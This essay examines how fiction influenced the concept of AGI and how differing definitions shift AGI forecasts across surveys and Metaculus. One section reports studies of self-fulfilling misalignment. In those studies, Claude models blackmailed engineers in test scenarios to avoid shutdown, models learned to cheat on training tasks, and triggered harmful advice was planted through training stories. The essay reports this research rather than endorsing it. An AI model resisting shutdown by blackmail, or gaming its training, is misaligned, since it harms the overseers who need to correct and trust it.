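None of these works shows anyone measuring a machine's generality by giving it a broad set of unfamiliar tasks and comparing its results with people's. Čapek's managers know what a robot costs and how many workers it replaces. HAL boasts that no computer of its series has ever made a mistake, and Skynet is put into service because of the bombers' perfect record. These are measures of price and reliability on familiar work, and in the last two cases the record does not predict what the machine does next.

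Uneven ability is also rare in fictional machines. Campbell's machines lack human intuition, but most fictional computers that can run a spacecraft or an economy seem competent at everything else that comes up in their stories. None of them is as uneven in ability as Hendrycks and colleagues found GPT-5 to be.

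## How far fiction shaped the research idea

A story can resemble a later theory without having influenced it. Campbell imagined machines that build their own successors long before Good did, but both men could have started from the theory of evolution, as Butler did, or from factories where machine tools made other machine tools. To establish influence, a historian needs evidence that a researcher knew the story and would have worked differently without it. Letters, citations and memoirs can often show that a researcher knew a story, but they rarely show what the researcher would have thought without it.

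### Turing, Good and Minsky

Turing's 1950 paper on whether machines can think lists the chapters about machines in Butler's *Erewhon* in its bibliography. In a 1951 lecture to the '51 Society in Manchester, *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory*, he argued that thinking machines would soon overtake people, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*.

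Butler therefore gave Turing at least a picture of machines gaining power, but probably not the reasoning, because Butler's machines gain power as people come to depend on them, while Turing's do so by thinking better. Turing's mother wrote that he was especially fond of the novel and that it possibly started him thinking about building an intelligent machine. But his later work relied on the idealised computer he described in 1936, which came from a problem in mathematical logic.

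Good worked with Turing as a codebreaker during the Second World War and discussed machine intelligence with him, so some of Butler's ideas may have reached Good through Turing. Good's 1965 article calls the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need to make. He immediately adds that this point is seldom made outside science fiction, and that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously. Later quotations of the passage often omit this remark. Good credited fiction with noticing the consequence, but no step in his argument relies on a story.

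With *2001*, the influence ran mainly from research to fiction. Kubrick consulted both Good and Marvin Minsky, a co-author of the Dartmouth proposal, while preparing the film. Clarke's novel credits them with making HAL possible by showing, in the 1980s, how neural networks could be generated automatically. HAL may have inspired younger researchers, but Good and Minsky had published their ideas before the film came out.

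Fiction also influenced Minsky. He recalled that after "Runaround" appeared in 1942, when he was 14, he never stopped thinking about how minds might work. He said this fifty years later, and he might have become interested in minds anyway, but few researchers have credited a particular story so directly.

### Vinge and the singularity

Vernor Vinge was a novelist who also taught mathematics at San Diego State University. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he lists a short January 1983 piece in the magazine *Omni* as his first published attempt at the idea of a technological singularity. Broderick (2012) instead cites works by Vinge from 1986 and 1993. The best known is *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium. In it, Vinge quotes Good's argument and says that Good "captured the essence of the runaway" but did not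 pursue its most disturbing consequences. Vinge thought that the kind of machine Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. In the essay's abstract, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops being well defined, as 1/x does when x is 0. Vinge used the word for a point beyond which people cannot foresee events, because the events depend on minds more intelligent than theirs. An earlier example of this use dates from 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technology approaching "some essential singularity". Vinge connected the word to Good's argument, and Chalmers later used it in the title of his paper.

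Vinge's conclusion goes further than Good's. Machines could become far more intelligent than people without becoming completely unpredictable to them. A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster, for example, can predict who will win but not which moves the grandmaster will make.

Writing fiction helped Vinge reach this idea. He suggests that science-fiction writers may have been the first to feel the effects of the singularity, because they try to write specific stories about what technology might do. Increasingly, he says, they met "an opaque wall across the future". He had faced this problem himself in the 1960s, when he proposed a story about a person with greatly increased intelligence. Campbell, by then a magazine editor, replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. Yudkowsky has said that reading Vinge's account of this problem as a teenager set the direction of his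 career.

There is therefore good evidence that fiction influenced how some people thought about superintelligence. But a writer's difficulty in imagining a superior mind is evidence about the limits of imagination, not about whether anyone can build such a mind or how quickly it would improve.

### Interviews with AI researchers

These examples concern a few famous people, who may not be typical. Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard (2022), in *What AI researchers read*, interviewed twenty working AI researchers in the United Kingdom about what they read for leisure. They combined the answers with existing evidence and identified six areas of AI in which literature plays a role:

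- what researchers choose to study
- their choice of career
- the formation of communities
- communication with the public
- thinking about ethics
- modelling how technology and society might develop together

Only the first of these is directly about the content of research. A novel could lead someone to become an AI researcher without affecting which algorithms they use, or give two colleagues something to talk about without affecting their work.

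Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard call the study a pilot and offer the six categories as a starting point for larger studies. Twenty interviews can show that a type of influence exists, but not how common it is. If ten of the twenty researchers had said that a book influenced their choice of career, the true share among all British AI researchers could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%, even if the twenty were a random sample. Researchers in other countries might answer differently. Interviews with AI researchers alone also cannot show whether they read more science fiction than chemists do, or whether an early interest in computers led them to both the books and the career.

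McCarty (2022), in *AI & SF?*, a message to a discussion group for digital humanities scholars, reports Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard's view that empirical studies were lacking before this one. He also cites the computer scientist Hector Levesque's definition of AI research as trying to get computers to act like the ones in films, and thinks Levesque was serious. The definition may partly describe researchers' ambitions, but they can't use it to tell whether they have succeeded, since computers in films behave in very different ways.

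### The technical line of descent

Much of the theory of AGI developed without obvious help from fiction. Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver came out of earlier work on proving theorems in logic. Ray Solomonoff, who attended the Dartmouth meeting in 1956, wanted to know how a machine should predict the next item in any sequence. He proposed considering every program that could have produced the sequence so far and giving more weight to the shorter ones. Andrey Kolmogorov independently developed a related measure, now called Kolmogorov complexity, and their work grew into the field of algorithmic information theory.

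Around 2000, Hutter combined Solomonoff's method of prediction with the theory of rational decisions into AIXI, his ideal agent. He and Legg then used the same weights as AIXI in their measure of universal intelligence. Each step answered a mathematical question that earlier work had left open, so the mathematics would probably be the same without stories about robots.

However, the people who did the technical work also read literature. *A Humanities-Centered History of Early AI* (Wiscomb, 2021), a dissertation based on Simon's papers, argues that literature influenced his life and work. This claim is about literature in general, so it does not imply that Simon took his ideas from stories about thinking machines.

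Fiction seems to have influenced some parts of the concept more than others. It contributed to researchers' motives and to their ideas of what might happen, and Vinge helped to name the outcome "the singularity". Its influence is much less evident in the definitions of generality, which came from mathematics, psychology and comparisons with human work.

### The argument from fictional origin

Some critics use the history of fiction to dismiss fears of AGI. Writing in Asia Times, Krikke traces these fears largely to *The Terminator* and *WarGames* (1983), in which a computer that controls America's nuclear missiles almost starts a war. He argues that much of the discussion of AGI draws more on science fiction than on the realities of machine learning. But he misremembers *WarGames*, saying that the computer considers mutual annihilation the only winning move. In the film, it simulates every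 strategy for nuclear war, finds that nobody wins, and decides that the only winning move is not to play.

Even if he is right about where the fears came from, this would discredit them only if people would hold them whatever the evidence. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is not evidence that the room is at 20 degrees, although it may happen to be right. Similarly, if someone fears AI because of a film they saw as a child, and no discovery about AI would make them more or less afraid, their fear is not evidence about the danger. The fear could still be correct, so even a successful argument of this kind would not settle how dangerous AI is.

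Krikke does not show that people's fears are so insensitive to evidence. Some people's fears probably are, particularly if those people expect a machine to turn against humanity as soon as it becomes conscious. Others first met the idea in a film but later examined the arguments for it, and they may give it up if those arguments fail. Turing and Good both warned about losing control of machines decades before the films that Krikke mentions. Researchers could test his explanation by checking whether people who have seen many such films change their minds less than others when given new evidence.

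Without such evidence, the argument commits the genetic fallacy, which is to reject a claim only because of where it came from. The physicist Leo Szilard read *The World Set Free*, H. G. Wells's novel about atomic bombs, in 1932, a year before he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The idea's appearance in a novel was no evidence either way about whether a bomb would work. Similarly, after watching *WarGames*, President Reagan asked his advisers whether someone could really break into the military's computers, and a week later the country's most senior general reported that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought.

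Yudkowsky warned against generalising from fictional evidence in a 2007 blog post. A novelist invents events because they make a good story, so the events are not a sample of what happens in the world. He was particularly concerned that people treat films as past cases to learn from, even when they know the films are invented.

Fiction is not evidence that AI will be dangerous or that it will be safe. *The Terminator* doesn't show that AI will attack people. Its human resistance doesn't show that people could win such a war either, since the plot depends on their having a chance. The same applies to Asimov's obedient robots, which are not evidence that engineers can make AI safe. Someone who dismisses a danger as "just science fiction" is also treating fiction as evidence, by counting the danger's appearance in stories against it. A story can still contain a good argument, but readers have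 to judge that argument as they would in an essay.

Krikke also makes arguments that do not depend on fiction. He says that no AI has permanently escaped human control, and that fear of runaway machines distracts people from harm that companies and governments already cause. He also worries that this fear will help a few corporations or states gain power by claiming that only they can contain AI. This is a good reason to be careful about who is given the job of containing AI, but it would apply equally if the danger were real.

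### Fear in the West and in Asia

Krikke contrasts Western fear of AI with attitudes in Asia, where he says people usually regard it as a tool or as infrastructure. Some survey results support him. In an Ipsos survey published in 2022, 78% of respondents in China agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 35% in the United States. But only 42% agreed in Japan, the usual example of a country with friendly fictional robots, such as Astro Boy and the robot cat Doraemon. Respondents in Mexico and Peru, where Hollywood films are also popular, were far more positive than Americans. The question was also about everyday products, so the answers are weak evidence about fear of AGI.

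Research on attitudes to robots gives similar reasons for doubt. Christoph Bartneck and colleagues (2007) surveyed 467 people in seven countries about their negative attitudes to robots. Participants from the United States were the most positive and those from Mexico the most negative, while the Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests. About half of the participants came from online communities for owners and fans of Aibo, a robot dog, so the sample does not represent whole countries. The results are still some evidence against the idea that American films make Americans afraid of robots.

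Some Asian fiction is frightening too. Osamu Tezuka, who created Astro Boy, also wrote *Phoenix: Future* (1967–68), in which computers govern the last human cities, disagree with each other and start a nuclear war. *R.U.R.* opened in Tokyo in 1924, three years after it opened in Prague. Japanese and Western audiences have therefore long shared some stories, and each has also had frightening and friendly ones of its own.

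Fiction may still explain part of the difference between countries, but economic growth, trust in government and experience of technology could explain it too. To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare people in the same country who have seen different amounts of such fiction. They would also have to allow for the possibility that people who already fear machines watch more films about them.

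### Stories in the training data

Fiction could also affect AI directly, because developers train language models on it. According to *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026), the journalist Alex Reisner found that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA model were fiction. A model trained on many stories about treacherous AI might act treacherously when told it is an AI. Researchers call this "self-fulfilling misalignment", with misalignment meaning behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers intend.

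In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues ran what they call the first controlled study of this hypothesis. They trained four versions of a fairly small language model from scratch, mostly on 550 billion tokens of text, and varied only the material about AI. One version had ordinary web text. Another had web text with most discussion of AI filtered out, including mentions of evil fictional computers such as HAL. The other two had ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, in which AIs behaved badly for one version and well for the other. Each version answered thousands of questions about what an AI assistant would do in a given situation, choosing between an acceptable option and a misaligned one. Some questions were based on articles and others on textbooks. The artificial documents described situations similar to those in the article questions, but the researchers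 wrote none for the textbook questions.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

What the models read about AI clearly affected their answers. But adding good examples had a much larger effect than adding bad ones, which made no difference on the textbook questions. A model that chose at random would score 50%, so neither 45% nor 51% shows a strong preference for misbehaviour. All four versions then received the same further training as chat assistants. The version with good examples still did best. When researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, it made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with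 34% for the version with ordinary text. But the version with bad examples now made fewer misaligned choices than the one with ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in later training.

The experiment also does not isolate the effect of fiction. The filter removed factual writing about AI as well as stories, and the artificial documents included research papers and news articles alongside science fiction and film plots. To measure it alone, researchers would have to remove only the stories.

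Anthropic has made a stronger claim, that text about AI influenced how its own models behave. In tests with invented scenarios, some models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports a rate of up to 96% for Claude Opus 4, and says that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done it. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Traces Claude’s ‘Blackmail’ Behavior to Online AI Narratives* reports the company's belief that the blackmail had its source in online writing about evil AIs that want to preserve themselves. The headline of Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) narrowed that source to dystopian science fiction.

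Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in their technical report, *Teaching Claude Why*. They think Claude treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and acted as it expected an AI in such a story to act, and they consider science fiction the most likely source of that expectation. As evidence, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude. They also trained a model on 14 million tokens of new stories about AIs that behaved well. Although the stories did not involve blackmail, this model misbehaved significantly less than one not trained on them. Training on a larger set that combined stories with documents about the principles Claude should follow reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

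These experiments show that stories can improve a model's behaviour, but not that other stories caused the problem. Kutasov and colleagues also reduced misbehaviour in a set of three tests from 22% to about 1% without stories, by training on only 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advised users about their own ethical dilemmas. They blame gaps in Claude's safety training for allowing the earlier expectations to show. Science fiction may have supplied those expectations, but nobody has tested this by training a version of Claude without it.

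Stories can affect a model's behavior even if they contain no AI. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people who give advice. In 100 of them, the adviser gave subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The trained model then gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which a user insulted it, and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on the harmless stories did so in 0.9% of conversations with insults.

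The model was also more likely to copy characters who resembled it. In another experiment, helpful characters started talking about bees when someone told them not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. The model mostly adopted the habit of talking about bees. If the same holds for ordinary fiction, the polite and helpful HAL could be a worse influence than the Terminator, although the experiment's stories were short, had little plot and came at the end of training.

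Later training can easily undo some of these effects. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who choose ships according to a fair-minded charter. They then gave it 8,192 practice examples in which following the charter and pursuing profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time, but only 13% of the time if the researchers had replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit. In conversation, the model's answers supported the charter about as often as before. A model's answers about how an AI should behave may therefore be a poor guide to how it acts.

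Other results conflict. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a 2025 Anthropic study in which models learned to cheat on their training tasks and then began to misbehave more widely. Training on documents that separated cheating from bad character prevented the wider misbehaviour. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), similar documents taught a model that such cheating was compatible with being well behaved but did not prevent the wider misbehaviour. Telling the model during training that the cheating was acceptable worked much better.

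## How definitions of AGI change forecasts

Two people who expect the same progress in AI can still give different dates for AGI if they have different thresholds in mind. Suppose everyone agreed on the following forecast, with invented figures, of the share of jobs machines will be able to do.

| Year | Remote jobs | Physical jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 30% | 5% |
| 2030 | 50% | 10% |
| 2035 | 85% | 35% |
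| 2040 | 100% | 65% |
| 2050 | 100% | 100% |

Forecasters who agree completely about the technology could seem to be up to 20 years apart because they define AGI differently. One who thinks an AGI must be able to do half of all remote jobs might predict 2030, one who requires all remote jobs might predict 2040, and one who requires all work, including physical work, might predict 2050.

The gap between the dates depends on the pace of progress. If everything after 2026 happened twice as fast, the three dates would be 2028, 2033 and 2038, a span of 10 years. The two later dates also depend on the hardest job in each group. If one remote job could not be automated until 2045, the second date would be five years later and the first would not change.

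### Tasks and occupations in surveys of researchers

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers to forecast when two milestones would be reached. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour is reached when the same is true of every occupation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports that the combined forecasts gave an even chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116, 69 years later.

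This gap is odd, because HLMI seems to include full automation. If machines can do every task in a nurse's job better and more cheaply than a nurse, they can do the job. Any work needed to coordinate the tasks is itself a task. Slow adoption doesn't explain the gap either, because respondents were told to consider only feasibility, and to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. They should therefore have expected full automation no later than HLMI.

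The two questions went to different people, and 774 answered the one about occupations. They first had to estimate when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be replaced. This probably drew their attention to the hardest cases, whereas someone who reads "every task" may picture a list of separate exercises. The survey cannot confirm this explanation, but the wording evidently had a very large effect.

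Earlier surveys found a similar gap. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey in which 352 machine learning researchers gave an even chance of HLMI within 45 years and of full automation within 122 years. In the 2022 survey, the even-chance dates were 2060 and 2164, 104 years apart. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier, so the gap shrank by a third. One would expect the gap to shrink if researchers had come to anticipate faster progress, as in the invented example.

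Some citations make the 2023 survey results look newer than they are. The paper appeared in a journal in October 2025, and a 2026 review for the RAND Corporation still treats the survey as the latest large one of its kind, but neither publication added new responses. The respondents had seen GPT-4 but not the agents of 2026.

The RAND review also misdescribes the two targets. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, although respondents were told to disregard adoption. When they discuss the 69-year gap, they define HLMI with the wording of an older survey, which covered only "most human professions" at the level of a typical human. That target would be much easier to reach, which would make the gap seem reasonable. Language models wrote most of the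 review's first draft and people checked it, which may be how the two surveys became confused.

Researchers do not always give an earlier date for an easier target. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which respondents gave an even chance that, by 2060, machines would beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of the economically relevant tasks in an American database of occupations. The 2016 survey had produced almost the same date, 2061, for the harder target of all tasks. Respondents may have reacted more to the general idea of human-level AI than to the exact threshold.

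The choice of respondents can also affect a forecast. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 of the 170 people who answered a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom were leading AI experts, while 72 had attended a conference on AGI. People who choose to work on AGI are likely to think it more achievable than other AI researchers do.

### The criteria on Metaculus

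Forecasting websites reduce this vagueness by writing resolution criteria, the conditions for deciding whether a predicted event has happened. Metaculus, where volunteers earn points for accurate forecasts, has two long-running questions about general AI. A user called Anthony (2020) wrote the weaker one, originally titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. Metaculus now calls its target "weakly general AI". Manifold, another forecasting site, uses the stronger question's criteria to settle its market *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

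| | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Language or knowledge | Score 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can tell what an ambiguous pronoun refers to | Average 90% on a large set of exam-style questions from many subjects |
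| Mathematics or programming | Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the pages | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Game or physical skill | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions |
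| Median on 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

The medians are those of Metaculus, from about 1,800 forecasters for the weaker question and 1,900 for the stronger one.

One system has to meet all four criteria and be integrated enough to explain its reasoning on an exam problem, or report its progress while it plays the game or builds the car. Developers therefore cannot simply join four specialised programs together. The weaker question allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data. The stronger question used to require at least 75% in every subject as well as an average of 90%, but Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* shows that by March 2026 only the average counted. Dropping a condition can make the predicted date earlier even if forecasters' views about AI stay the same.

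A public demonstration or a confident and credible statement by the system's developers can settle either question. If people dispute whether a system meets the weaker criteria, the question's author and two AI experts vote. The official date is when someone first publicly described the system and its abilities, even if the vote takes place much later.

The stronger question is harder than the weaker one and also adds a physical task. A program that outperformed experts at every desk job would fail that task if nobody had connected it to a suitable robot. The same program might count as an AGI under the Cattell-Horn-Carroll definition, which leaves out physical ability.

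This may explain an apparent contradiction in the forecasts. The median Metaculus forecast for the time between weakly general AI and superintelligence is 28 months. Adding that to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first general AI system. Adding medians is inexact, and only 357 people answered the question about superintelligence. But a superintelligent program could appear before anyone demonstrates one that can build a model car.

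### Why the weaker question's date moved

The median forecasts for two Metaculus questions, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) and *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), have not always moved in the same direction.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | | April 2030 |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | July 2032 |
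| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

From August to October 2025 both dates moved later, which suggests that forecasters had become less confident about the pace of progress. Over the next nine months the weaker question's date moved another ten months later, while the stronger question's moved eight months earlier. The stronger question's change may mean little, because its median moved seven months in less than three weeks, from April 2033 on 26 February 2026, as recorded by Longterm Wiki, to September 2032. Still, if growing pessimism about AI progress had moved the weaker date later, it should have moved the stronger one later too.

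The weaker question's criteria explain this better. In February 2026, according to Blockchain News (2026), the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick wrote that AI models had met every criterion except the Atari game, though this was not an official ruling. A trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* had bet against it because of the game and the requirement for a unified system. Forecasters had also pushed back their dates for the game. The median for Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* was July 2025 in December 2024, but January 2026 by the following May. That question is harder because it gives the AI only half an hour to learn the game, and it had only about 60 forecasters.

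The game may have delayed the question partly because few people have a reason to run the test. A company can attract customers by showing that its model writes good software, but it gains little by showing that the model can learn an old video game under these exact rules. It was also hard to predict that the game would be the last remaining criterion. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) predicted that the Turing test would be the hardest, because it is the only criterion with judges who try to make the machine fail. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* has since described a Turing test in which judges picked the AI as the human 73% of the time.

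The passage of time also pushes back the date of an unresolved question. In August 2025, forecasters gave a 25% chance that weakly general AI would arrive before 9 January 2026, a 50% chance that it would arrive before 19 April 2027, and a 75% chance that it would arrive before 5 June 2030. Suppose January 2026 passed and everyone agreed that no system had qualified. The remaining 75% of the probability would have to be divided in half to find the new median, which would be at the point where the old probability reached

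25% + 75% / 2 = 62.5%

If the probability between April 2027 and June 2030 was spread evenly, the new median was in November 2028. A forecaster could therefore have moved the median by a year and a half without becoming more pessimistic about future progress. The effect on the stronger question was much smaller, because Metaculus forecasters had given its criteria only a 25% chance of being met before late November 2027, and most of that probability was for dates that had not yet passed.

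Between July and October 2026, both dates moved earlier, by about one year for weakly general AI and two years for the first general AI system. This looks like a change of opinion about progress. By October, forecasters also gave a 25% chance that weakly general AI had arrived before 23 September 2026, more than a month earlier. Some may have left old forecasts unchanged, but the dating rule also makes it reasonable to think that a qualifying system already exists and that nobody has yet tested it on all four criteria.

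### Recent forecasts compared

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (forecasters with strong records). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts the panel made between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It defines AGI as an AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median panelist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

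The condition makes the date earlier than an unconditional forecast would be. Someone who held both median expert views would give the following chance of AGI by 2050:

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

The experts' even-chance date would therefore be after 2050. A newspaper that left out the condition would make them sound more confident than they were.

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts several milestones, one of the earliest being an automated coder, an AI that could do all the programming at an AI company. Its model also uses a much more demanding target, an AI that at least matches the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Sarma and colleagues report that in late 2025 the scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his date for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030. An AI that met the demanding target could also program, so anyone who expects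 such an AI by 2030 should expect an automated coder by then or sooner. Quoting the date for the coder as a date for AGI would make the group seem to expect AGI sooner than it does.

| Target | Condition | Respondents | Date asked | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI: machines do every task better and more cheaply | Feasibility, not adoption | AI researchers | 2023 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour: the same for every occupation | Feasibility, not adoption | 774 AI researchers | 2023 | 2116 |
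| Weakly general AI: four criteria, including an Atari game | None | About 1,800 Metaculus forecasters | October 2026 | September 2027 |
| First general AI system: four criteria, including a model car | None | About 1,900 Metaculus forecasters | October 2026 | November 2030 |
| Better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Most panelists agree before 2100 that AGI exists | Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April to May 2026 | 2050 |
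| The same | The same | Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters | April to May 2026 | 2047 |
| AGI, by the standard of the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks | None stated | Daniel Kokotajlo | Late 2025 | About 2030 |

Definitions explain part of the 20-year difference between the Metaculus forecasters and the institute's experts, because succeeding at four demonstrations requires much less than mastering every non-physical occupation. They do not explain why Kokotajlo's date is also about 20 years earlier than the experts', since his target is roughly as demanding as theirs.

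### Capability, deployment and social change

Sarma and colleagues find a wide range of other targets in use, including definitions already discussed, such as OpenAI's and the Cattell-Horn-Carroll one. Another target is AI that can do scientific research at an expert level, from forming a hypothesis to running the experiment. Forecasters of transformative AI often use a tenfold acceleration in economic growth as their target.

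Sarma and colleagues sort these targets into three stages. A capability first exists, usually inside the company that developed it. It then becomes part of widely used products and working practices, and finally it measurably affects productivity, employment or security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because they are describing different stages.

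The delay between stages can be long. American factories began to adopt electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across manufacturing. Software spreads much faster. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but signing up for a chatbot is much easier than redesigning a factory. A very capable AI might also help overcome obstacles to its own adoption, which electricity could not do.

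The right event to forecast depends on who needs the forecast. A government preparing for new cyberattacks needs to know when a capability first exists, since an attack could cause damage before anyone sells the system as a product. A government planning to retrain workers has more time and can watch for changes in employment. In exercises that RAND ran in 2024, participants recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they would have.

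### Disagreement under a shared definition

Forecasters who agreed on a target and a stage would still make very different forecasts. Sarma and colleagues write that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. A 2025 survey asked experts how likely AI was to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. The question was fairly precise, so it is very unlikely that they disagreed this much because they understood it differently.

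Forecasters who share a definition of AGI can still disagree about when it will arrive, partly because they expect different rates of progress. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In late 2025 it estimated a horizon of almost five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. Suppose two forecasters agree to call a system an AGI when its horizon reaches 2,000 hours, about a working year. That is 400 times five hours, or about 8.6 doublings. If the horizon doubles every seven months, as it did on average from 2019 to 2025, such a system will arrive in late 2030. If it doubles every four months, the system will arrive in late 2028. In May 2026 METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. This supports the faster rate, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with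 its current tasks.

Forecasters also disagree about whether trends like this will continue. Some expect present methods to reach AGI with more computing power and small improvements. Others, such as LeCun, think language models lack abilities that only a new approach can supply. More benchmark gains might not settle this disagreement, because both sides expect them. Sarma and colleagues suggest checking whether larger models also improve on problems unlike those in their training data, particularly long problems that require an understanding of causes.

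Forecasters also disagree about whether progress will accelerate once AI does much of the research. Forecasts that AGI will arrive soon usually assume it will. People who expect bottlenecks to prevent that acceleration can accept the same definition of AGI and the same estimate of current abilities but still predict a much later date.

Disagreements about adoption should not affect a forecast for HLMI, which concerns feasibility, but they can move a forecast of economic transformation by decades. The evidence is also hard to interpret. In a METR trial, experienced programmers using early-2025 AI tools took 19% longer to finish their work, although they thought the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but the result is a reason not to rely on users' own estimates of how much AI helps them.

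On Metaculus, the median forecasts for weakly general AI and the first general AI system are a little over three years apart. That gap is smaller than the spread for the first general AI system alone, where the middle half of the probability covers eight and a half years, from March 2028 to October 2036. Since the definition is fixed, this spread comes from disagreement between forecasters and each forecaster's own uncertainty. In the AI Impacts survey, by contrast, changing "every task" to every occupation moved the date by 69 years. The choice of definition therefore seems to matter more when the target is distant and the wording leaves much unspecified.

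A change of definition also cannot explain why most dates have moved earlier. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of forecasters and finds that all of them shortened their estimates in recent years, although they were forecasting different things. It considers none of the groups especially reliable. These shorter estimates are evidence that people now expect faster progress, but the groups read the same news and may share the same mistakes.

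### What makes a target forecastable

People learn most from a forecast when they can find out fairly soon whether it was right. That requires a clear test, someone to run it and a rule for settling disputes. The standard of comparison should also stay fixed, as in the 2019 survey, which compared machines with people paid to do each task in that year. Otherwise, workers who improve with the help of AI would keep raising the standard that AI has to meet.

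Forecasters rarely get this kind of feedback on questions about AGI, because nobody has yet settled one in a way that they all accept. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about the arrival of AI. It could not distinguish experts' predictions from those of non-experts or from earlier failed predictions. Success with short-term questions may not carry over to questions about AGI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but about a year earlier they did significantly worse on conditional ones. Governments often need conditional forecasts, for example to compare how soon AGI would arrive with and without limits on computing power.

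Making a target precise usually means replacing it with a measurable proxy, which can be much easier to achieve. A developer could train one model on Winograd schemas, SAT problems and *Montezuma's Revenge*, and it might pass those three tests without being able to learn anything else of that difficulty. The Turing test is harder to prepare for because the judges can choose their questions. Sarma and colleagues think that forecasting platforms' narrow criteria probably make their dates earlier than those of surveys with broader targets. Adding criteria does not necessarily solve the problem, because a requirement such as assembling a model car can exclude a system that most people would consider an AGI.

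A proxy also becomes less informative when developers try to score well on it (Goodhart's law). Metaculus's stronger question takes its exam questions from MMLU, a public benchmark. When researchers hid one of the answer options from a question, GPT-4 supplied the missing option 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the test during training. The rule that lets developers settle a forecasting question with a credible statement creates another risk, because a company may benefit from announcing that it has built the first general AI.

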